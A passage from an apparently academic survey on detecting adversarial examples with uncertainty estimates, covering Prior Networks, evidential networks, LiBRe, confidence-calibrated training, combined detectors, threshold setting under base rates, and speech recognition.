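Nobody can label an image with its correct Dirichlet distribution, so Malinin and Gales construct the targets by hand. For an ordinary training image, the parameter of the correct class is $\beta + 1$ and all the others are 1. A large $\beta$, such as 100, gives a sharp distribution around the correct class. For an unfamiliar image, $\beta$ is 0, which makes the distribution flat. The loss adds up the KL divergences between targets and outputs over both kinds of image. Training a Prior Network on CIFAR-10 therefore requires a second dataset to supply the unfamiliar images. Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

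A flat target needlessly discards the correct answer when an attacked image's true class is known. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) therefore uses a $\beta$ such as 1 for attacked images, so that the network learns to favour the correct class only weakly. With ten classes, the target's mutual information is 0.035 for an ordinary image and 0.343 for an attacked one, so a network that learned both targets would easily separate the two kinds of image.

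The 2019 paper also reversed the KL divergence, because the original direction worked badly on ambiguous images. Suppose half the images of a certain kind are labelled 1 and the other half 2, so that their targets are (101, 1) and (1, 101) respectively. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{output})$, heavily penalises an output that puts little probability where a target has some. The network can only output a single Dirichlet, which therefore has to cover both corners. The best compromise is about (0.21, 0.21), which has a mutual information of 0.46. The network would thus report more ignorance about a merely ambiguous image than a flat target represents.

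With the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{output} \,\|\, \text{target})$, the best output parameters are the average of the target parameters, here (51, 51), which gives a mutual information of 0.005. An experiment with three overlapping artificial classes supported this analysis. After forward training, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. After reverse training, it was correctly higher outside the data.

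The reverse version also classified more accurately. Without any auxiliary loss, it misclassified 7.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 14.7% for the forward version and 8.0% for an ordinary network. The 2018 detector still used the forward divergence.

### Prior Networks under attack

An attack fails if it does not change the network's prediction or if the detector flags it. Malinin and Gales therefore measured a joint success rate, the share of attempted attacks that change the prediction and escape detection. They report it at the detection threshold where it equals the false positive rate, the share of harmless images flagged. A joint success rate of 15% therefore means that 15% of harmless images are flagged, which few operators would accept.

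A 2018 study compared four detectors on CIFAR-10, training each five times. An ordinary network used predictive entropy as its score, and the other three detectors used mutual information. Two of those three were Prior Networks. One learned uncertainty only from CIFAR-100, while the second also trained on FGSM images of varying strength. The second network's error rate on clean images was 8.2%, about the same as the ordinary network's 8.0%.

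| Detector | Peak joint success of BIM and MIM | Evasive attacks that reached the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Over 90% | Almost 100% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Over 90% | Lower than for the ordinary network |
| Prior Network, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 45% |
| Prior Network, CIFAR-100 and FGSM | 15% | 40% |

The middle column is for attackers who have full access to the network but do not know about the detector. Values above 50% mean that the network appeared more certain about attacked images than clean ones, as Smith and Gal had found for entropy. Training on unfamiliar photographs helped only a little. Malinin and Gales argue that because CIFAR-100 images are natural photographs, they lie on the data manifold, so the network learns nothing from them about the space away from it, where most attacks end up. Adding FGSM images filled part of that space and also helped against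 the iterative attacks BIM and MIM.

The evasive attacks in the last column were designed to change the label without changing the uncertainty. The attacker takes the network's output for the clean image, swaps the values of the two most likely classes, and searches for an image that produces the swapped output. The swap leaves every uncertainty score the same, because none depends on which class has which value. Malinin and Gales ran MIM this way for up to 100 steps, with pixel changes of up to 40, evidently on a 0–255 scale. The attack defeated the ordinary network completely but reached the target class less than half the time on the Prior Networks, whose ROC-AUC fell by only about 0.1. Evasive attacks computed on one training run and transferred to another failed against every detector.

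They concluded that adversarial attacks are not a great security concern given suitable uncertainty measures, but also called for tests with stronger attacks. The 2019 paper gives two reasons to doubt this conclusion. In 2018 the attacker swapped the Dirichlet parameters themselves. Malinin and Gales later found that this goal was harder to optimise than swapping the averaged class probabilities and produced less aggressive attacks. They also raised the number of steps to 1,000.

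In this stronger test, which allowed pixel changes of up to 30, attacks on the retrained Prior Network reached a joint success rate of 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The rate was 0.5, the worst possible value in this test, for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and dropout versions of both. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks transferred from a network identical except for its initial weights again failed entirely.

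A successful attack on the Prior Network thus took more computation, but an attacker can easily run a thousand gradient steps on one small image. The figure of 0.25 also depends on the operator accepting that a quarter of all harmless images will be flagged. At a lower false positive rate, more attacks would get through. Every attack in the test obeyed an $L_\infty$ limit, and Malinin and Gales say they had not yet tried the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack.

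### Evidence instead of examples

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, also train a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, but without any unfamiliar or attacked images. They replace the softmax layer with one that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class, and set

$$\alpha_c = e_c + 1, \qquad u = \frac{C}{\alpha_0}$$

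where $u$ is the uncertainty. With no evidence, every parameter is 1 and $u$ is 1, which they read as "I do not know". If a ten-class network finds 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, then $\alpha_0$ is 50, $u$ is 0.2 and the average probability of that class is 0.82.

The main loss term is the expected squared error between the true label and a prediction drawn from the Dirichlet. It equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. A second term removes the evidence for the correct class and penalises the KL divergence between the resulting Dirichlet and the flat Dirichlet, which shrinks the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten training epochs, because too large a weight at the start could leave the network with no evidence for any class.

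Evidential learning uses only ordinary training images, and in this respect it is closer to dropout than to a Prior Network. The network learns to assign little evidence to images it cannot classify. Whether it does the same for attacked images depends on how this behaviour generalises.

Sensoy and colleagues tested the evidential network with FGSM on MNIST and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, measuring uncertainty by predictive entropy. On MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy under attack but was overconfident throughout, even when it was wrong. The evidential network was very uncertain about its wrong predictions. On the CIFAR-10 classes, it was again more uncertain about its errors than the other methods were. The dropout result conflicts with Li and Gal's, whose dropout networks became very uncertain under FGSM on the same digits. The two studies used different architectures,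 and dropout's behaviour away from the data may depend on such choices. Sensoy and colleagues did not measure detection rates or try an iterative attack, so their result shows only that the network becomes uncertain after a single large step.

### An independent test of Dirichlet networks

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four kinds of Dirichlet network against the same attacks in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. PriorNet is a Prior Network trained with the reverse divergence, using CIFAR-100 as its unfamiliar data. EvNet is the evidential network. PostNet estimates how densely the training data lie around an input and derives the Dirichlet parameters from that density. DDNet learns to reproduce an ensemble's predictions as a single Dirichlet.

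The attack was PGD with an $L_2$ limit, designed only to change the predicted label. The detection score was the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution itself, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. Detection performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged images that are attacked against the share of attacked images that are flagged. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives about 0.31.

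| Network (CIFAR-10) | Limit of 0.2 | Limit of 1.0 | Limit of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.669 | 0.329 | 0.312 |
| PriorNet | 0.560 | 0.492 | 0.354 |
| DDNet | 0.605 | 0.387 | 0.314 |
| EvNet | 0.469 | 0.463 | 0.425 |

On CIFAR-10, larger changes were harder to detect, although Kopetzki and colleagues had expected them to be easier because they take an image further from the data. At the largest limit, PostNet and DDNet reported less uncertainty for almost every attacked image than for the clean ones. The attack was not designed to lower uncertainty, but it did so by pushing images deep into a wrong class, as Feinman and colleagues had also found with dropout. Other uncertainty measures did no better. FGSM was easier to detect, at least with PostNet and DDNet, which suggests that the FGSM test of the evidential network was too lenient. The main exception to the poor detection was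 a set of sensor readings from electric motors, where PostNet reached 0.990 at the largest limit, perhaps because density estimation works better on such tables of numbers than on images.

These results agree with those of Malinin and Gales more than they contradict them. In 2018, a Prior Network trained only on CIFAR-100 also did badly under iterative attacks. Kopetzki and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which made the predicted labels more robust but did not improve detection for any of the four models. However, they describe it as standard adversarial training, which does not require a network to output a wide Dirichlet on attacked images. The Prior Network that performed best for Malinin and Gales had learned to do this, so the independent test neither confirms nor refutes its results.

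### Training on noise

Generating attacks during training is slow, and the network may learn to recognise only those attacks. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) avoided both problems by training on random noise instead. LiBRe, short for Lightweight Bayesian Refinement, is added to an already trained network. It makes 20 copies of the last block of layers and leaves the earlier layers shared, so an image passes through most of the network only once. Fine-tuning then assigns each training image to a randomly chosen copy, which helps the copies become different from one another.

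To make the copies disagree about altered images, Deng and colleagues add uniform random noise to every training image. They pick two copies $a$ and $b$ at random and maximise

$$\min\big(\|z^{(a)} - z^{(b)}\|_2^2,\; \gamma\big)$$

where $z$ is the list of features that a copy produces for the noisy image. The cap $\gamma$ stops the reward once the copies differ enough. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was 0.5, because ordinary images usually scored below that. The detector's score is the variance of the features across all 20 copies, taken before the softmax.

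After six rounds of fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.1% before. The table gives the ROC-AUC for detecting attacks that change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. DIM is a form of MIM that randomly transforms the image at each step. The Carlini-Wagner entry combines that attack's loss with BIM's steps. The last column is for an attacker who lowers the feature variance while changing the predicted label.

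| Attack | Dropout | LiBRe | LiBRe, attacker also lowers uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.607 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIM | 0.628 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| MIM | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.163 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.036 |

LiBRe was nearly perfect at detecting attacks when the attacker was unaware of the detector. It also detected attacks transferred from a different network, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.982, compared with 0.605 to 0.723 for dropout.

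Much of this came from the choice of score. When Deng and colleagues used softmax variance instead of feature variance, LiBRe's ROC-AUC under PGD fell from 0.994 to 0.361, and dropout's fell from 1.000 to 0.049. They suggest that the softmax discards information that is needed for detection but not for predicting the class. The softmax is also flat at high confidence, which hides differences between logits and would have the same effect.

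Training on noise also mattered. When Deng and colleagues added the same term to a simpler Bayesian network, with a Gaussian distribution over the weights of its last layers, the network's ROC-AUC under FGSM rose from 0.029 to 0.990. But a network that has learned to be uncertain about noisy photographs will probably flag harmless grainy ones too. Deng and colleagues compared attacked images only with normal ones, so they did not measure how often this happens.

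The last column shows that detection mostly failed once the attacker also minimised the uncertainty. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.04 and 0.25 for seven of ten attacks, so the network was usually less uncertain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. FGSM remained detectable, probably because the attacker has only one step to achieve both goals. Deng and colleagues concede that LiBRe is likely to fail if the attacker has full access, and recommend it for cases where the attacker doesn't know about it. They propose adding adversarial training as future work.

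### Confidence that fades with the size of the attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained a network against an attacker trying to evade the detector. Their score is the confidence of a single network, so it does not measure disagreement, but they also specified the uncertainty in advance.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct class everywhere within the limit $\epsilon$. Stutz and colleagues argue that this confidence has no sensible continuation beyond the limit, so adversarial examples often lie just outside it. Their method instead teaches the network to lose confidence as the change $\delta$ grows. With $C$ classes, the target for an attacked image is

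$$\lambda \cdot (\text{correct label}) + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{C}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ sets how quickly the target confidence falls as the attack changes the image more. With $\rho = 10$ and ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 when the attack uses a tenth of its permitted change, and 0.10, which is chance level, when it uses half. Half of every training batch is clean images, which keep their full labels.

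At prediction time, the detector rejects any input for which the network's confidence falls below a threshold, set so that the detector rejects at most 1% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. Ordinary attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct class, which is enough to change the label but may leave an image that the detector rejects. The attack used in training instead maximises the network's confidence in any wrong class.

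This also removes a contradiction in adversarial training. If two images of different classes lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, ordinary adversarial training requires confident but conflicting predictions at the same points. In a simplified case with two such images, Stutz and colleagues prove that the best classifier under ordinary adversarial training always gets the rarer one wrong. With their method, the best classifier gets both right because it can be unsure between them.

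Stutz and colleagues tested their defence with seven attacks that maximised confidence, adapting each to four distance measures and using up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps. They counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. They report that a network trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks became more robust to larger changes and to other distance measures, and lost less accuracy on clean images than under ordinary adversarial training. Their evaluation was more demanding than those used for the evidential network and for LiBRe's main results, though the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks.

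### Which future attacks the training covers

All the methods that train on altered or unfamiliar images depend on those images being representative of unseen attacks. Uniform noise almost never produces the changes that an attacker finds, as Gal and Smith's comparison of noise with MIM showed for an ordinary network. Deng and colleagues defend it on the grounds that it includes every kind of adversarial example, which is true in principle because any change within the limit could be drawn. But training on noise sets the uncertainty at typical points around an image and leaves it nearly unconstrained at the rare points an attacker looks for. This fits LiBRe's collapse when the attacker began to search for low uncertainty.

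Training on actual attacks samples those rare points, but only the ones that a particular attack reaches. Training Prior Networks on FGSM images improved their detection of BIM and MIM, so some of the learning carries over to other attacks. That result doesn't establish that it carries over to other distance measures, which Stutz and colleagues tested and Malinin and Gales did not. The training attack's goal also matters. The network learns from FGSM images where its label is easily changed, and from images that maximise wrong confidence where the detector is easily fooled.

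Attacks that stay on the data manifold are harder to cover with any training set. If the altered image is itself a plausible photograph, the loss penalizes low uncertainty on attacked images and high uncertainty on natural ones, but the network has no basis for telling them apart. Malinin and Gales accept that some of these attacks are unavoidable, because if a classifier makes mistakes on natural images, an attacker will always be able to find a mistake near some natural images.

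## Combining signals and setting the alarm threshold

Instead of retraining the network, one can add a second measurement that reacts to the attacks disagreement misses. The detector then needs a rule for combining the two signals and a threshold for raising the alarm. The right threshold depends on both the detector and how rare attacks are.

### A detector built from dropout and density

Feinman and colleagues combined dropout uncertainty with the density estimate described earlier. Their detector processes an image $x$ in four steps.

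1. Run the image through the network 50 times with dropout on, and compute the softmax variance. This is the uncertainty $u(x)$.
2. Record the predicted class $t$ and the activations $\phi(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer.
3. Compare these activations with those of every training image in class $t$, which gives the density $d(x)$.
4. Standardise both numbers and combine them by logistic regression into a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1.

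The formulas for the last two steps are

$$d(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{h^2}\right), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(w_0 + w_1 u(x) + w_2 d(x))\big)}$$

where $X_t$ is the set of training images in class $t$. A training image adds almost 1 to the density if its activations nearly match those of $x$, and almost 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth $h$ determines what counts as far. If it is too small, the density drops to nearly zero between training images, so ordinary new images look isolated. If it is too large, real gaps in the data disappear. The best value varies between datasets: when *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) rebuilt the detector, it used 1.26 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

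To fit the three weights, Feinman and colleagues attacked every training image that the network classified correctly, using FGSM, BIM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Their claim that the method is oblivious to the attack algorithm holds for the two measurements but not for the weights, which were fitted and tested on the same four attacks. A regression with only three weights can't memorise an attack, but it can give more weight to the signal that works better against it.

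### Noisy images as harmless inputs

The harmless class in this test contains each original image and a noisy copy of it. For FGSM and BIM, the copy has Gaussian noise with the same average $L_2$ size as the attack's changes. For JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which here also changed only some of the pixels, the copy has as many pixels changed as in the attack, but they are chosen at random and set to their minimum or maximum value.

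The noisy copies keep a detector from scoring well just by reacting to noise. On MNIST, when BIM ran well past the decision boundary, dropout uncertainty was higher on the adversarial image than on the original digit in 60.7% of cases, but higher than on a copy with random noise of the same size in only 35.6%. Comparing only with clean digits would have suggested that dropout could weakly detect this attack, even though random noise usually raised the uncertainty more.

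Random noise is only one kind of harmless change, however. Blur, compression and poor lighting could also raise the score, and the test did not include them.

### Results and what disagreement marks

The table gives the ROC-AUC of the combined detector. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
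| BIM, run well past the boundary | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| Overall | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.902 |

The two signals together did better than either alone. On CIFAR-10, the detector's best result was against the version of BIM that continued past the boundary. This attack rarely raised dropout uncertainty but nearly always lowered density, so density probably contributed most to the result. The regression may also have treated unusually low uncertainty as a sign of attack, which would have been possible if Feinman and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each attack. It is unclear from their description whether they did.

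The two versions of BIM attacked the same network and differed only in when they stopped, but uncertainty rose in 83.4% of cases for one and 4.0% for the other. High uncertainty is therefore a more reliable sign that an image is near a decision boundary than that it has been attacked. Harmless ambiguous images also lie near a boundary, and a determined attacker can push an image far beyond it.

The density signal has not held up well in later tests. Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10 it was higher for the attacked image than for the original in 80% of cases. *MEAD* (2022) tested the combined detector on the same dataset against PGD attacks that limited the sum of all pixel changes. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.540 to 0.724 across four attack objectives tested one at a time. In a worst-case test that combined the objectives, it fell to 0.413 under the smaller of two limits and 0.369 under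 the larger. To catch 95% of attacks, the detector had to flag between 92% and 97% of harmless images, about as many as flagging at random would.

### Closeness to the predicted class

A later combination, in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021), replaces the density estimate with a second network. This network learns to predict an image's true class from the first network's last hidden layer. Its training set contained clean, noisy and BIM-attacked images, all with their correct labels. The closeness score is the probability that the second network assigns to the class the first network predicts. If an attack makes the first network classify a cat as a dog but the second still classifies it as a cat, the score is close to zero.

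Tuna and colleagues used logistic regression to combine closeness with four dropout measures: softmax variance, predictive entropy, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the ratio of the variance to that estimate. The table shows the ROC-AUC under BIM. Clean and noisy images make up the harmless class, and pixels are scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images | Largest pixel change | Softmax variance | Closeness | All five signals |
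|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| MNIST digits | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On the two simpler datasets, the signals complement each other. Dropout variance works better when the attack only just crosses the decision boundary, and closeness works better when it goes further past. In a separate test on a single image, uncertainty peaked at about the attack strength where the prediction changed and then fell, which again links disagreement to the boundary.

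Closeness measures conflict between two networks, but unlike in an ensemble, one of the two was trained on attacked images. Like any method trained on attacks, it can therefore fail against attacks it has not seen. The second network was trained on BIM, and the ROC-AUC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 was only 0.55 at the larger limit. The combined scores may also be slightly too high, since Tuna and colleagues do not mention fitting the regression on separate images.

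### Entropy under occlusion

Another approach is to keep the network fixed and vary the image. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a dark square across the image, classify the image at each position, and average the entropies of the predictions. A clean image usually keeps its class when the square covers a small part of it, while the prediction for an attacked image often becomes uncertain.

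The score uses the formula for expected entropy, with masked copies of the image instead of dropout passes, so it does not measure disagreement among the predictions. As Li and colleagues say, it also reflects changes in the predicted class, but only when confidence falls too.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 7-by-7-pixel square and equal numbers of clean and attacked images. It caught 97% of JSMA images with a precision (the share of flagged images that were attacked) of 95.1%, which implies that it flagged 5% of the clean ones. It caught 81% of BIM images, but the precision of 59.1% implies that it also flagged 56% of the clean ones. An attack that pushes images far into the wrong class is again the hardest to detect. Detection was also worse with a less accurate classifier, because its predictions on clean images were less certain.

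These results are optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and recorded the best result. An operator has to choose one threshold before knowing which attack will come.

### Setting the threshold on harmless data

An operator can set the threshold without any adversarial examples.

1. Set aside harmless inputs that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the detector. They should include noisy and ambiguous inputs in realistic proportions.
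2. Compute the detector's score for each one.
3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1%, and place the threshold $\tau$ so that this share of the scores lies above it. With 10,000 inputs, $\tau$ is the 100th highest score.
4. Keep $\tau$ fixed and measure the true positive rate on a separate test set, for every attack of interest.

If new harmless inputs come from the same source as the ones set aside, their scores will exceed $\tau$ about 1% of the time. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that tuning a threshold on the test data easily inflates results, and recommends using a separate validation set.

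The number of harmless inputs limits how low a false positive rate one can verify. With $n$ inputs and a true rate of $\alpha$, the measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. For $\alpha = 0.01\%$, only one of those inputs would exceed the threshold on average, so the measurement would be nearly useless. Measuring that rate to within about a tenth of its value requires a million harmless inputs.

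An overall false-alarm rate can also hide that one group gets most of the false alarms. Suppose 5% of harmless photographs are grainy, and the detector flags 10.5% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is 1%, but users whose poor cameras take grainy photographs face a rate 21 times as high as everyone else's. It is therefore worth measuring the rate separately for each kind of harmless input.

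### Why ROC-AUC alone misleads

Two detectors can have the same ROC-AUC but catch very different shares of attacks at a usable threshold. Suppose detector A ranks 60% of attacked images above every harmless one and cannot distinguish the other 40% from harmless images. Its ROC-AUC is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Detector B ranks 60% of harmless images below every attacked one and cannot distinguish the other 40% from attacked images. Its ROC-AUC is also 0.8. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 60.4% of attacks and B catches 2.5%.

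In *MEAD*, the highest ROC-AUC for the dropout and density detector was 0.724. Even in that case, at the threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, the detector also flagged 91.9% of harmless images.

Reporting the true positive rate at a few low false positive rates avoids this problem. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021), for example, reports it at 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the ROC-AUC. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends computing the area under the curve only up to the highest false positive rate an operator could tolerate. It examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

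### The base rate of attacks

Even a good true positive rate at a low false positive rate does not tell an operator how many alarms will be real. That also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all inputs that are attacks:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95, and 999,900 harmless inputs, of which it flags 9,999. Only 0.94% of the 10,094 alarms are real attacks.

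The table gives the share of alarms that are real at other rates, with the detector always catching 95% of attacks.

| Attacks among all inputs | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 48.7% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 48.7% |

The first row corresponds to a benchmark with one attacked, one clean and one noisy version of every image, like that of Feinman and colleagues. A detector whose alarms are almost always right on such a benchmark could raise 99 false alarms out of every 100 in use. With false positives at 1%, catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms in the last row only from 0.94% to 0.99%, so most of the improvement has to come from fewer false positives.

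Network security has faced the same problem for decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. He finds that most machine-learning detectors still flag about one harmless event in a hundred, and that only rare exceptions flag as few as one in a thousand.

Several alarms from the same sender are much stronger evidence than one. In the example, an alarm is 95 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless input. Suppose one sender in 10,000 is an attacker who sends only attacks. If a sender submits two inputs and the detector flags both inputs, the probability that the sender is an attacker is 47%. If the sender submits three and the detector flags all three, it is 99%. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which would not be true for a sender with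 a grainy camera, whose harmless photographs might all exceed the threshold.

### Testing a batch of inputs

Batch detectors pool evidence across inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones to decide whether the two come from the same distribution. It combines two statistics computed from the features of a single fixed network.

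- **Variance discrepancy** compares how widely the features spread across the images in each set. It measures variation between different images, whereas disagreement measures variation between predictions for one image.
- **Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** adds Gaussian noise to each image several times and compares how the features vary in response. This is closer to disagreement, but the variation comes from the image instead of the weights. In an artificial two-dimensional problem, the statistic rose from 0 to 1.64 as the points moved closer to the decision boundary, so it too responds to nearness.

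The detector sets the alarm threshold with a permutation test. It pools the batch with the reference set, splits the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the combined statistic, repeating this many times. If the batch is clean, the original split is like any other random split, so its statistic has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. The detector flags only batches that rank there, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% without any assumption about the attack.

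On CIFAR-10, against PGD attacks that changed pixels by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the method flagged essentially every batch of ten attacked images, while an earlier batch test flagged 29%. Detection becomes harder when clean images are mixed into the batch, which Zhou and colleagues measured with a stronger attack and a reference set of 100 images.

| Attacked share of the batch | Batches of 50 flagged | Batches of 1,000 flagged |
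|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

Their analysis shows that when the share of attacked images halves, detection requires about four times as many effective samples. For $n$ reference images and a batch of $m$, the effective number is $nm/(n+m)$, which stays below $n$ however large the batch is. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 33 to 91.

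A batch test is suited to detecting an attacker who sends many adversarial images close together. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the attacks arrive separately, a batch of 50 almost never contains more than one. One adversarial image is 2% of the batch, and at that share the test flagged no more than 5% of batches, which is its allowed false-alarm rate. In a million harmless inputs, that rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms, covering 50,000 inputs. The test does not identify which inputs in a flagged batch are adversarial, although Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each contributes to the statistic.

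The guarantee also requires clean batches to come from the same distribution as the reference set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs of the same ten classes, the two statistics flagged 9.8% and 7.8% of batches instead of 5%. When Zhou and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of these batches, each statistic still caught more than 99.5% of the batches made with PGD. This supports including clean data that differs slightly from the reference set when setting any threshold.

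### Handling a flagged input

Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare, so the response to an alarm has to be acceptable for harmless inputs too.

Rejecting the input is the simplest response and requires no further computation. In the base-rate example, however, this means rejecting 9,999 harmless inputs to stop 95 attacks. That may be tolerable if a user can take another photograph, but a vehicle that rejects a camera image needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down.

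Sending flagged inputs to a person works well for images because a person can usually still see what an attacked image shows. The reviewer only has to supply the right class, not recognise the attack. If each review takes 30 seconds, the 10,094 alarms require about 84 hours of work, or 53 minutes for every attack caught. Some of the time spent on false alarms is still useful, since they often include ambiguous inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway. The main limits are the delay and the number of reviewers, and the operator can choose a threshold to fit them. A team that can review 1,000 images per million inputs needs a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

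Passing the input to a slower, more robust model avoids the delay of human review. If the second model needs 100 times the computation of the first and receives 1% of inputs, it roughly doubles the total computation for classification. A detector that runs 20 dropout passes through a whole network on every input multiplies that computation by about 20. The second model helps only if the attack does not fool it too, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

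Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system can also respond to batch alarms by limiting how fast the suspicious source can send inputs. This makes a harmless user wait but doesn't cause wrong or missing answers, and it slows down an attacker who needs many attempts. A system can combine these responses, for instance by slowing the source after the first alarm and calling in a reviewer only if more follow.

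## Detection in speech, segmentation, sensor data and language

A speech recogniser computes class probabilities for each short time step of a recording. A segmentation network computes them for each pixel of an image, with classes such as road, car and pedestrian. Each time step or pixel has its own uncertainty, but an operator usually wants one alarm for the whole recording or image, so the detector has to combine these uncertainties into a single score.

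### Pooling uncertainty over many outputs

The two most common ways of pooling are the mean and the maximum:

$$s_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_n(x), \qquad s_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_{n}\, u_n(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs and $u_n$ is the uncertainty of output $n$, such as its entropy.

The mean can miss an attack that affects only a few outputs. Suppose a recording has 100 time steps, each with an entropy of 0.1, and an attack raises two of them to 1.5. The mean rises only to 0.128, while the maximum rises to 1.5.

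The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single uncertain step in a harmless recording can cause a false alarm. If each harmless step independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a recording of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm and one of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. Neighbouring steps are not independent, so the true rates would be lower, but they would still grow with length. In segmentation, an image of 512 by 1,024 pixels has more than half a million outputs, and networks are often unsure along the edges of objects. The maximum would therefore be high for almost every image, which makes the mean the more natural choice.

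### Four networks for spoken digits

Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, compared several sources and measures of uncertainty on a recogniser for spoken digit sequences. A neural network gives each time step probabilities over 95 states, which represent parts of spoken words, and a decoder then finds the most likely sequence of digits. The researchers built four versions of the network: an ordinary one, an ensemble of five, a dropout network with 100 passes, and a Bayesian network with five weight samples. On clean recordings, word accuracy ranged from 97.3% for dropout to 99.4% for the ensemble.

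In each targeted attack, the attacker tried to make the recogniser output a random sequence of one to five digits. Software worked out the state needed at each time step for that sequence, and PGD then altered the recording to produce those states. The attacker had full access to the recogniser but did not try to evade the detector.

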